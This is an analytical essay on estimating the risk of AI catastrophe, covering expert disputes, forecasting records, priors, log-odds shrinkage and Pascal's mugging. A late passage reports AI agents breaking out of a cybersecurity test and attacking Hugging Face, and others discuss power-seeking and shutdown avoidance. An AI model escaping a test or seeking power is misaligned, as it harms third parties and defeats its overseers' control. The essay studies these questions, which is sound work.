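Other critics suspected that the warnings about AI were a marketing campaign. Sean Goedecke replied in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that people in the field had been writing about this danger since the mid-2000s. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cited the 2024 round of the AI researcher survey. More than half of its 1,580 participants, most of them academics with no company affiliation, put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. The survey is good evidence that people who don't work for AI companies worry too, but weaker evidence that 10% is right, because the academics may share the biases that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

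The mathematician Timothy Gowers took the danger seriously without offering an estimate. He agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he was less worried than its founder. He did not know how worried to be, and he wanted more people to work on the question because so much was at stake.

### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long been skeptical of AI doom. On September 20 Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" and suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions rather than who persuades an audience.

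In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered Pinker with some of Pinker's own predictions. GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, and in 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would not fix such failures, but GPT-4 handled the sum easily. In 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially, and it kept improving fast. These mistakes are a reason to discount his views on what AI will be able to do. They have less bearing on whether a very capable AI would kill people, which he also disputes.

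Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, criticized Alexander for putting the probability of extinction between one in five and one in three without giving dates. This is a fair complaint, because nobody can score a probability that has no deadline. Pinker pointed instead to 2027, which Alexander and his co-authors had called the most likely year in their scenario "AI 2027". But in the passage Pinker quotes, the extermination happens in mid-2030.

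### What listeners hear

Defenders of p(doom) often say that a probability only reports a person's state of mind. In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Dean Valentine (2026) thinks that most listeners take it to mean more than that. The probabilities they normally get from experts, such as the chance of rain or the odds of surviving an operation, come from a known procedure. A client whose financial adviser quoted a 0.05% chance of ruin would be angry to learn that it was a guess, even an honest one.

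Valentine suggests several alternatives but sees a drawback in each. A researcher could explain that there are no good models and then give her number, but people will quote the number without the explanation. She could say there is "a small but serious chance", but that omits her estimate. Citing a survey leaves out her own opinion, and refusing to give any figure tells people very little.

Journalists and even forecasting organisations can change the meaning of a figure when they repeat it. An example is the 25% that people often attribute to Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that an interviewer asked him for his p(doom) on stage in September 2025. He said he hated the term and put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%. The interviewer had asked about AI ending in "disaster", according to a post reproduced in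 TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*. In the quoted remarks, Amodei mentions neither extinction nor a deadline. His two figures also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mediocre future, so he was probably speaking loosely.

A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute cited the Axios article in its announcement of the AIRO dashboard and described the figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. He had earlier given a 10–25% chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilization. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had similarly presented that estimate as the probability that AI destroys humanity.

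### How well forecasters predicted AI progress

Nobody can score forecasts of extinction, but some forecasts about AI itself can now be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these more useful, and accept that getting them right is evidence of skill at predicting further milestones. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Todd included his own forecasts, which were usually bolder than average.

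| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
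| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that anyone who uses these forecasts at all should prefer the superforecasters to the AI experts, because training in forecasting usually helps more than knowledge of a subject. But the experts predicted recent AI progress more accurately. Sempere (2023) had suggested a possible reason in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. Forecasters who practise on short-range questions learn to expect less change than most people do, and this expectation may mislead them about longer periods.

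The misses in the table are not independent. Todd thinks many of the early forecasts were too low because people didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, so one wrong assumption may explain several of the errors. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Todd's results are a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' doubt that very advanced AI would arrive in time. But even when the superforecasters assumed it would, their median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, so correcting their view of AI progress would not bring them close to Hubinger's 10%. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether advanced AI would kill everyone, and no forecast in Todd's review tests that.

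### AI forecasters and rare events

AI models have recently become about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026), who had dismissed the models a year earlier, reports that by July they were statistically level with skilled humans on ForecastBench, a standard test. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) describes a Metaculus contest in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals still did better than every individual AI.

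The Forecasting Research Institute uses the ForecastBench result to argue that AIRO's forecasts deserve some trust. But Alexander (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026) reports that nobody knows how far this skill extends to less ordinary questions. When the institute tested models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts he spoke to thought the models had improved but were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. Estimates of how much a policy would reduce AI risk are also conditional forecasts, and they require judging whether the policy would cause the reduction.

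Forecasters have also underestimated AI. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September.

Unlike people, AI forecasters can answer thousands of questions without tiring. That makes it practical to test whether they overestimate small probabilities, which might take about 1,000 questions on rare events. AIRO includes forecasts of much smaller harms than extinction, some only six months ahead, so some results will arrive soon. Researchers could then correct the models' forecasts of disasters that kill thousands of people, but applying the same correction to extinction would mean extrapolating far beyond the data, as with the terrorist attacks.

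## Which prior to use for AI catastrophe, and how far it lowers the estimate

A donor who wants to adjust a researcher's 10% estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe toward a prior must first choose a prior. Narayanan and Kapoor think no past cases resemble AI closely enough to provide one. People who argue about AI risk use past cases anyway, and their choice of reference class can change the prior by a factor of tens of thousands.

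### Four reference classes

The best-measured survival record is humanity's own. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction is μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have about one chance in a million of surviving 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, it would have one chance in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. Counting from the first members of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the second bound from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, these three rates give extinction probabilities of about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

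A species that died out early would have left nobody to study its record, which could make survival look easier than it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this bias and found that their limits on extinction risk rise by less than a factor of two if the ability to do science appears by chance at a steady rate. The bigger weakness is that the record covers only dangers our ancestors faced. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would wipe out humanity, the extinction risk that year was more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit.

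Skeptics often point to failed predictions of doom. If something has not happened in n tries, Laplace's rule of succession puts its chance of happening on the next try at 1/(n + 2), assuming that every rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. A skeptic who collects 1,000 failed predictions of the end of the world would give the next one about a 0.1% chance of coming true. But nobody can add a success to this list, because no one would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction.

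Predictions of smaller disasters don't have this problem. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, lists nuclear power, genetically modified crops, trains and bicycles as technologies whose dangers people overestimated. He called these examples anecdotal and wanted someone to study how often people overreact and how often they underreact. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives an example of underreaction, the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* despite engineers' warnings. The engineers were right, although they also had no large trials to draw on.

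Someone could also count only technologies that experts thought might cause a global catastrophe, such as nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and particle colliders. None has destroyed humanity. If there have been ten such technologies, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of destroying humanity, or about 8%. If there have been a hundred, the chance is about 1%. With so few cases, the answer depends mostly on the rule's starting assumption.

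It also matters why people survived earlier technologies. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed arguments about AI from a long-running podcast. On the podcast, Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is overstated, argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible, argued that people can recover from an ordinary cyberattack but get no second chance after extinction. If Yampolskiy is right, earlier technologies have a good record because people learned from failures, and they could not learn from an extinction.

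The highest priors come from cases in which a species met a more capable one. Many of the concerned participants in the 2023 forecasting project started from this comparison. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* counts about 543 vertebrate species lost since 1900. That is nearly 2% of the 29,400 species in the study, and natural causes would account for only about 9 losses between 1900 and 2050. All other human species have gone extinct, and our lineage probably caused some of those extinctions.

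The prior therefore depends on whether people facing AI are more like an average vertebrate or more like Neanderthals. People have some protection that most extinct species lacked. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate people across a very wide range of environments, and that people can learn about a threat and respond. Unlike any displaced animal, people are also designing what might displace them. The comparison also assumes that AI will be more capable than people and will pursue its own ends. A skeptic who gives that assumption a one in ten chance of being true should cut the 2% to 0.2%.

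### The most influential century

MacAskill's 2019 post proposed a far lower prior for a slightly different claim, that we live at the most influential time in history, when money or effort spent directly on improving the long-run future does the most expected good. A preventable AI catastrophe that would determine humanity's whole future could easily make this the most influential time.

He supposed that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years. That chance alone gives civilisation an expected future of a million centuries, so he put the prior for this century being the most influential at 1 in a million. If only the first tenth of those centuries are candidates, the prior rises to 1 in 100,000.

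MacAskill then asked how far the evidence could raise this prior. Many generations have had reason to think their own time was decisive, including people who lived through the Reformation and the world wars. If a century that isn't the most influential has a 1% chance of looking as if it is, that appearance multiplies the odds by at most 100, which raises 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Reaching 1 in 10 would require a multiplier of about 10,000, whereas a medical trial that barely passes the usual test of significance provides a multiplier of only about 3. MacAskill thought that anyone whose reasoning puts her at the most important moment in history should suspect the reasoning, just as someone who deals a shuffled pack of cards in perfect order should suspect the shuffle. His final estimate was between 0.1% and 1%, though he said it felt "very made-up".

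Toby Ord argued in a comment on MacAskill's post that the result depended mostly on the choice of prior. He thought the prior should fall over time, because an early extinction prevents any later one. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule gives about a 1 in 2,000 chance that the first decisive event comes in the next century. Ord preferred to count people instead of centuries, which raises the figure to 5%, because about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. Another standard starting assumption halves both figures. Someone unsure which prior to use, who gives 90% credence to MacAskill's one in a million and 10% to Ord's 5%, has a prior of 0.5%.

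MacAskill objected that Laplace's rule would give the first person ever born a 50% chance of being the strongest person who will ever live, even if she knew that billions would follow. He added that the answer depends on whether counting starts with the first humans, the first mammals or the industrial revolution. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength, since one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one later. He also conceded a problem with his prior, which gives humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of having got this far without a decisive event if time is counted in centuries.

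Ord's best point was that MacAskill's method "proves too much", because it implies that extinction in the next century is almost impossible before anyone has examined any evidence about weapons or viruses. In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), Mogensen traces this to an assumption that humanity survives. MacAskill had already restated his claim in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He still found it unlikely that we live at the most influential time, but he now described us as a few people among an astronomical number still to come. If a trillion trillion people follow us, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion.

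But suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive are the last. If they are, the million most influential people remaining must be among them, so the chance that any one of them is in that million is at least 10% × 1 million / 7.7 billion, or 1 in 77,000. That is more than thirteen orders of magnitude higher. Mogensen's calculation shows that a prior that assumes a vast future can't be used to argue that the risk of extinction is low. It doesn't show that extinction is likely, because he assumed the 10%.

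| Starting point | Prior |
|---|---|
| MacAskill's most influential century | 0.0001% to 0.001% |
| Natural extinction in a century, from the survival of *Homo* | probably below 0.01% |
| Ord's prior, counting centuries | 0.05% |
| Natural extinction in a century, from the survival of *Homo sapiens* | probably below 0.1% |
| 1,000 failed predictions of the end of the world | 0.1% |
| 100 dangerous technologies | 1% |
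| Vertebrate species lost since 1900 | 2% |
| Ord's prior, counting people | 5% |
| 10 dangerous technologies | 8% |

### When a stated probability already includes a prior

Suppose a researcher started from 0.1%, studied AI for some years and now gives 10%. Her odds have gone from 1:999 to 1:9, so her evidence multiplied them by 111. Her 10% is a posterior, which means it already includes her prior. If she now worries that it is speculative and moves it halfway back toward 0.1% on a logarithmic scale, she uses the same prior twice and ends at about 1%, as if her evidence had multiplied the odds by only about 10. If she has good reason to think she overrated her evidence, she should lower the 111 and recalculate the posterior. MacAskill's figure of 0.1% to 1% also includes a very low prior, so anyone who shrinks it further for being speculative repeats a correction he has already made.

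A donor who hears the researcher's 10%, by contrast, should shrink it somewhat, because to her it is evidence about the risk and may be wrong. Ideally she would find out the researcher's prior and apply only the researcher's evidence to her own. If her prior is one in a million and she fully trusts the multiplier of 111, she should end at about 0.01%. But few researchers can say what their prior was, so the donor usually has to treat the 10% as a single rough measurement.

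### The calculation in log odds

On the log-odds scale, a probability of 0.1% is ln(0.001/0.999) = −6.91 and a probability of 10% is ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. A donor who trusts her prior and the researcher equally takes the average:

0.5 × (−6.91) + 0.5 × (−2.20) = −4.55

Converting back from log odds gives odds of about 0.0106, or a probability of 1.0%. This is the log-normal method from GiveWell's debate, applied to odds instead of value. The weight on the researcher's figure is σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ²), where σ₀ and σ are the spreads of the prior and of the researcher's errors, both in log odds.

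| Weight on the stated 10% | Result with a prior of 0.1% | Result with a prior of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13% | 0.0002% |
| 20% | 0.26% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 80% | 4.2% | 1.1% |

With a prior of 0.1%, even a donor who gives the researcher's estimate only 20% of the weight arrives at about 1 in 400. Ordinary skepticism lowers the estimate by one or two orders of magnitude at most. That reduction matters a great deal to someone comparing AI work with malaria nets, but people still insure against risks of 1 in 400.

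The donor gets a tiny probability only if her prior is extreme and she is very confident in it. With a prior of one in a million and a weight of 5% on the researcher's estimate, she ends at about 1 in 560,000. That weight implies that σ is more than four times σ₀. If she thinks her own prior is typically right to within a factor of ten, she must think the researcher is typically wrong by a factor of more than 10,000. Few people could justify that much trust in one reference class, given how much the classes disagree.

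These results are medians, but expected-value calculations use the mean. If the prior and the researcher's errors each have a spread of one order of magnitude, the 1.0% in the table corresponds to a mean of about 3%. The 0.1% prior is also a median, and with that spread its mean is about 1%.

### The chance that a reassuring argument is wrong

A skeptic might reach a tiny probability through an argument instead of a reference class. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

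P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts a risk at one in a billion. Its argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Giving an argument only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed is generous. One study of biomedical papers estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A safety analysis for an American particle collider put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake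 was about 0.3%.

The collider ran for five years before two other researchers noticed a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth having survived so far, but anyone able to make that argument must live on a planet that survived. After correcting for this, they estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so the danger was still small despite the flaw.

Some of the probabilities people give are too low for even a nearly certain argument to support. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider said the probability of a black-hole disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the physics had a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, and a disaster had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in that case, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times the physicist's upper limit.

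Arguments that AI is safe are much less secure than particle physics. Gowers used to argue that an AI would need wants in order to want to kill everyone. He now thinks that people who know the subject have long had replies to arguments like his. If a skeptic's argument puts the risk at one in a million, but the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed and the risk would be 1% if it were, her overall estimate of the risk should be about 0.1%.

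This reasoning is limited because the floor is only as high as the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, which is usually the hardest number to estimate. Several independent arguments can also lower the floor, as separate lines of evidence about black holes did for the Large Hadron Collider.

Ord and colleagues note that a small chance of error hardly changes a moderate estimate, perhaps moving it from 10% to 10.001%. It does lower estimates that are close to certainty. Larger doubts can lower a moderate estimate too. If there is a 50% chance that the case for a 10% risk is worthless, and the risk would be 0.1% in that event, the estimate falls to about 5%.

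Some critics worried that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that nobody knows of a way for a pencil to do that, so not dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous and the two risks cancel. This reply does not apply to AI, because people have proposed definite ways for it to cause a catastrophe. But the floor applies only to p, the probability of catastrophe, and does not show that any particular programme would reduce p.

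### What should move a skeptic

A skeptic who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1% needs evidence that multiplies her odds by about 10 to reach 1%, and by 111 to reach 10%. The multiplier is the probability of seeing the evidence if AI is heading for catastrophe, divided by the probability of seeing it if AI is not. Alarming news may barely change her estimate if it was almost as likely in a safe world.

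One of the main arguments for expecting a catastrophe is that power helps with almost any goal, so capable AI agents will seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent may not seek power even when it would help with its goals. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he cares about other things too. He also argues that an agent that wants some power may not want so much that it would permanently disempower humanity.

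Researchers have found agents that learned the wrong goal, such as one that was trained to open chests but learned to collect keys instead. Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused.

Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Turner and colleagues, who proved that for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where an agent can count sheep but never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would then choose Dreamland. He concludes that counting possible rewards reveals little about the goals that training will produce.

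Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that they will. He proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to pick an option that expands what it can bring about without ruling anything out. But most real choices involve giving something up. He also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what such an agent will do. The idea predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal.

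Neither paper should change a skeptic's estimate much. Philosophers would probably find gaps in the argument for AI risk even if the danger were real, because nobody can yet prove much about future systems. Suppose a paper like Thorstad's had an 80% chance of appearing if AI is heading for catastrophe and a 95% chance otherwise. Its appearance would then multiply the odds of catastrophe by 0.84, which lowers an estimate of 10% to 8.6% and one of 0.1% to 0.08%. The effect is much larger for someone whose estimate depended on the argument. If the argument had raised her odds tenfold and she now thinks it worthless, she should drop from 10% to about 1.1%.

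Thorstad's cancer example shows what a chatbot said it would do, but there is also evidence from what AI agents have done. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Gowers began writing about extinction risk, he had not read about the incident in detail and did not yet know about some of its more disturbing aspects.

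The incident is good evidence that agents will sometimes get around restrictions, and that a model's polite refusal in conversation doesn't reliably predict how it will act. It is weaker evidence that agents would seek lasting power over people, since an agent could break out of a test for many other reasons. If such an incident had a 90% chance of happening by now in a world heading for catastrophe and a 45% chance otherwise, it doubles the odds of catastrophe, and a skeptic who started at a probability of 0.1% should move to 0.2%. If she had thought it only 5% likely in a safe world, it multiplies the odds by 18, and she should move to about 1.8%. If similar agents broke out of another test soon afterwards, she couldn't multiply by the full amount again, because both incidents might have the same cause.

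A skeptic who writes down such probabilities in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that she had expected the incident. She should also not read too much into good behaviour. If Tarsney is right, agents with no prospect of great power may not seek it, whatever their goals are, so their restraint is only weak evidence about what more capable agents would do.

Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree mostly about causes and forecasts, such as whether people can recover from AI failures, and rarely about current facts. More break-outs of the same kind may therefore change few minds. A skeptic would learn more from seeing whether developers can stop them. LeCun's expectation that countermeasures follow breakthroughs would be much harder to maintain if agents kept breaking out after repeated, serious attempts to prevent it, and used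 their access to gain resources that no task required. A pessimist would have reason to lower her estimate if the fixes worked on far more capable agents with much wider access.

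## Pascal's mugging and the proposed ways to resist it

Suppose a donor has weighed the evidence and trusts her estimate that an enormous payoff has a tiny probability. She still has to decide whether the product of the probability and the payoff should determine what she does. Philosophers test answers to this question on Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky introduced in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007).

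In Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless you give him five dollars. One arrow means an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated powers, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows give a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion layers high, and the stranger's number, with four, is far larger. He is almost certainly lying. But even if the chance that he is telling the truth were a decimal point followed by millions of zeros and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give an expected number of deaths too large to imagine. Yudkowsky would not have paid, but he could not say which rule of reasoning justified refusing.

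Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retells the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to take Pascal's wallet and repay ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing the money. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal lowers his estimate because he doubts the man has that much.

The mugger then claims that he can grant any finite amount of happy life. He asks how likely it is that he has this power and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10¹⁸. Pascal values happy days in proportion to their number, and his wallet is worth one of them, so his expected gain is

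10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal hands over the wallet. If he made a mistake, it may have come before he calculated the expected value. When the mugger promised money, Pascal lowered his probability of being paid as the sum rose. But when the mugger promised happy days, Pascal committed to one probability for every possible promise, and the mugger then chose a promise large enough to outweigh it.

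### How the mugging differs from Pascal's wager

The historical Blaise Pascal argued that any chance of eternal life in heaven outweighs whatever a person could gain on Earth. Some critics of this wager reply that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven. If each offers an infinite reward, the expected values are all infinite and give no reason to prefer one god to another. Other critics doubt that infinite values make sense at all.

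The mugger's offer is finite, so neither reply works against him. He might do the opposite of what he promises, but that possibility would have to balance the promise almost exactly to cancel it. Suppose there is a 10⁻²⁰ chance that paying him saves 10⁵⁰ lives, and a chance smaller by one part in a million that paying him kills 10⁵⁰ people. The two chances differ by 10⁻²⁶, so paying him still saves 10²⁴ lives in expectation.

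The mugging depends on two conditions. First, value must have no upper limit, so that the mugger can make the promised outcome as many times better as he likes by adding lives or days. Second, the probability that he will keep his promise must fall more slowly than the promise grows. He gains nothing by promising more if each doubling of the promise halves that probability, but he can always win by promising enough if each doubling lowers it by only a tenth.

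Under one standard way of setting priors, the second condition is easy to meet. Each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability, so a story that takes 332 bits gets a prior of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky thought that Bostrom's 10¹⁸ days were too few to cause trouble. He accepted that the penalty might also offset a promise to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, because a full description of the mugger's powers and home universe would be long. But a mugger can promise 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ lives by adding a few symbols. For the penalty to offset that promise, the description would have to be about 10¹⁰⁰ bits long, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

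### Making large promises less probable

A reasoner could instead use a prior that falls at least as fast as the promised payoff grows. Karnofsky's bell curve does this, and the economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for doing so. Only a few people can be solely responsible for the fate of the same N others, so someone picked at random from everyone who exists has only about a 1/N chance of being one of them. Yudkowsky called this reduction in probability a leverage penalty.

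If the prior probability that the mugger can save N lives is 1/N, the size of his promise cancels out of the expected value. Suppose he tears open the sky, and this is a billion times more likely if he is honest than if he isn't. The probability that he is honest rises to about a billion divided by N, so paying him saves about a billion lives in expectation, however large N is. Even without any evidence, he offers about one expected life for five dollars, so paying still looks worthwhile. Adding up every possible promise also gives an infinite total, because each contributes about one expected life. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to combine the leverage penalty with the penalty for long descriptions.

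The drawback is that no evidence could convince such a reasoner that a very large promise is true. A human brain can't take in enough information in a lifetime to overcome a prior of 1 in 10^(10¹⁰⁰). The reasoner would also have to reject a simple, well-tested theory of physics if it implied that humanity could have that many descendants.

This problem doesn't arise for every large number. Yudkowsky supposed that the reachable universe could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the roughly 10¹¹ people who have lived so far determine whether it does. The leverage penalty gives a prior of about 10⁻⁶⁸ for being one of those people. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and he thought people get this much by looking around, because hardly anyone else in such a universe would see a room on Earth. His answer assumes there aren't vast numbers of simulated people seeing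 similar rooms.

If the sky did open, Yudkowsky would pay and conclude that his prior had been wrong. He admitted that this is incoherent, since someone who expects to revise a prior that way should arguably revise it now, and he called the problem "wide-open". Hanson's argument also applies only to power over other people. Bostrom's mugger promises all the happy days to Pascal himself, and one very long life isn't improbable just because few people can control the fate of many others.

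### Putting a limit on value

Pascal could keep his probabilities and deny that value is unlimited. If no number of happy days could be worth more than a trillion wallets to him, the expected value of the mugger's best offer is at most 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹², or 0.0001 of a wallet.

Risk aversion protects Pascal from the mugger only if there is an upper limit on how much he values any number of days. If he valued N days at the square root of N, each extra day would matter less than the one before, but the mugger could still persuade him by promising a little more than 10³² days.

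Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show what a ceiling costs. Suppose that 10¹⁰ years of happy life is already very close to it, and that a fair coin decides between these outcomes:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Option B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

Someone who accepts this ceiling may have to choose A, because the extra happy years in B add less value than one second of misery takes away. The choice involves no tiny probabilities, so she can't defend it by saying that acting on them is absurd.

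If the ceiling applies to the total value of the world, her choices also depend on places she can't affect. Enough happy people in distant galaxies would bring the total so close to the ceiling that ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost no value. A ceiling can even favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia with a well-documented happy past, where historians can't quite rule out that someone faked the records. A policy that helps a few people only if the records are fake could then rank above one that helps everyone only if they are genuine, because a world with a terrible past is further below the ceiling, where helping people adds more value.

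If the mugger threatens harm rather than offering a reward, resisting by bounding value requires a limit on how bad outcomes can be. To refuse Yudkowsky's mugger on this basis, a person must hold that after enough deaths, further deaths hardly make things worse. Beckstead and Thomas find this harder to believe than a limit on how good outcomes can be.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nick Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this idea. Smith argues that because people have limited time and computing power, a decision rule has to tolerate small errors, including treating a tiny probability as zero. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, replies that if people may ignore a chance of one in a million, the same tolerance should let them ignore two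 in a million, then three, and eventually everything. He also points out that Smith's preferred version would not protect Pascal from the mugger, because it sets the threshold below the probability of the least likely outcome whenever the number of outcomes is finite.

Monton argues that maximizing expected value works well over many repeated gambles, but people live only once, and nobody lives long enough to take the mugger's gamble 10 quadrillion times. Wilkinson answers that huge numbers of people make moral choices, so even extreme long shots should eventually pay off for the world as a whole. But if eight billion people each took an independent gamble at Pascal's odds every day, they could expect about one success every 3,400 years.

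The thresholds people have suggested are very far apart:

| Probability | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Lifetime chance of dying in a car crash |
| 1 in 10,000 | Threshold of the 18th-century naturalist Buffon |
| 1 in 100,000 | Threshold that Beckstead and Thomas use as an example |
| About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton's threshold |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | Pascal's probability that the mugger will deliver |

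The programme imagined earlier, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing extinction, would count under Monton's threshold but not under Buffon's. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, gives a reason to distrust a threshold as high as Buffon's. Around 2000, physicists put an upper bound of 1 in 50,000 on the chance that a collider experiment would destroy the Earth. Kent pointed out that a risk that high would mean about 100,000 expected deaths among people then alive.

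A threshold also raises the question of what counts as one outcome. Suppose the devil offers someone a 50% chance of ten happy years. If "ten happy years" is one outcome, its probability is far above any threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, and if each counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability below the threshold and she should ignore them all. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, concludes that a rule for ignoring improbable possibilities must depend on how someone divides them up.

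Repeated risks cause a similar problem. Someone who ignores chances below 1 in 100,000 would accept a penny to take a 1 in 200,000 chance of dying. If she did this 100,000 times, she would be taking a 39% chance of dying for $1,000. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests adding up related risks first and applying the threshold to the total. A driver would then wear a seatbelt because of her 1 in 100 lifetime risk, even if the risk on any one trip is negligible. But she would still need a rule for deciding which risks to add together.

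Beckstead and Thomas describe a repair that they call tail discounting. A person ranks outcomes from worst to best and sets aside the extreme ends except to break ties, rather than considering each outcome separately. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, she sets aside the best outcomes whose combined probability is below that. This solves the problem of the ten happy years, but one life with a probability just above 1 in 100,000 then counts for more than 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. According to Cibinel (2023), any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities either brings back fanatical choices or leads to circular preferences, and letting the threshold vary with context does not help.

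### Why every theory has a cost

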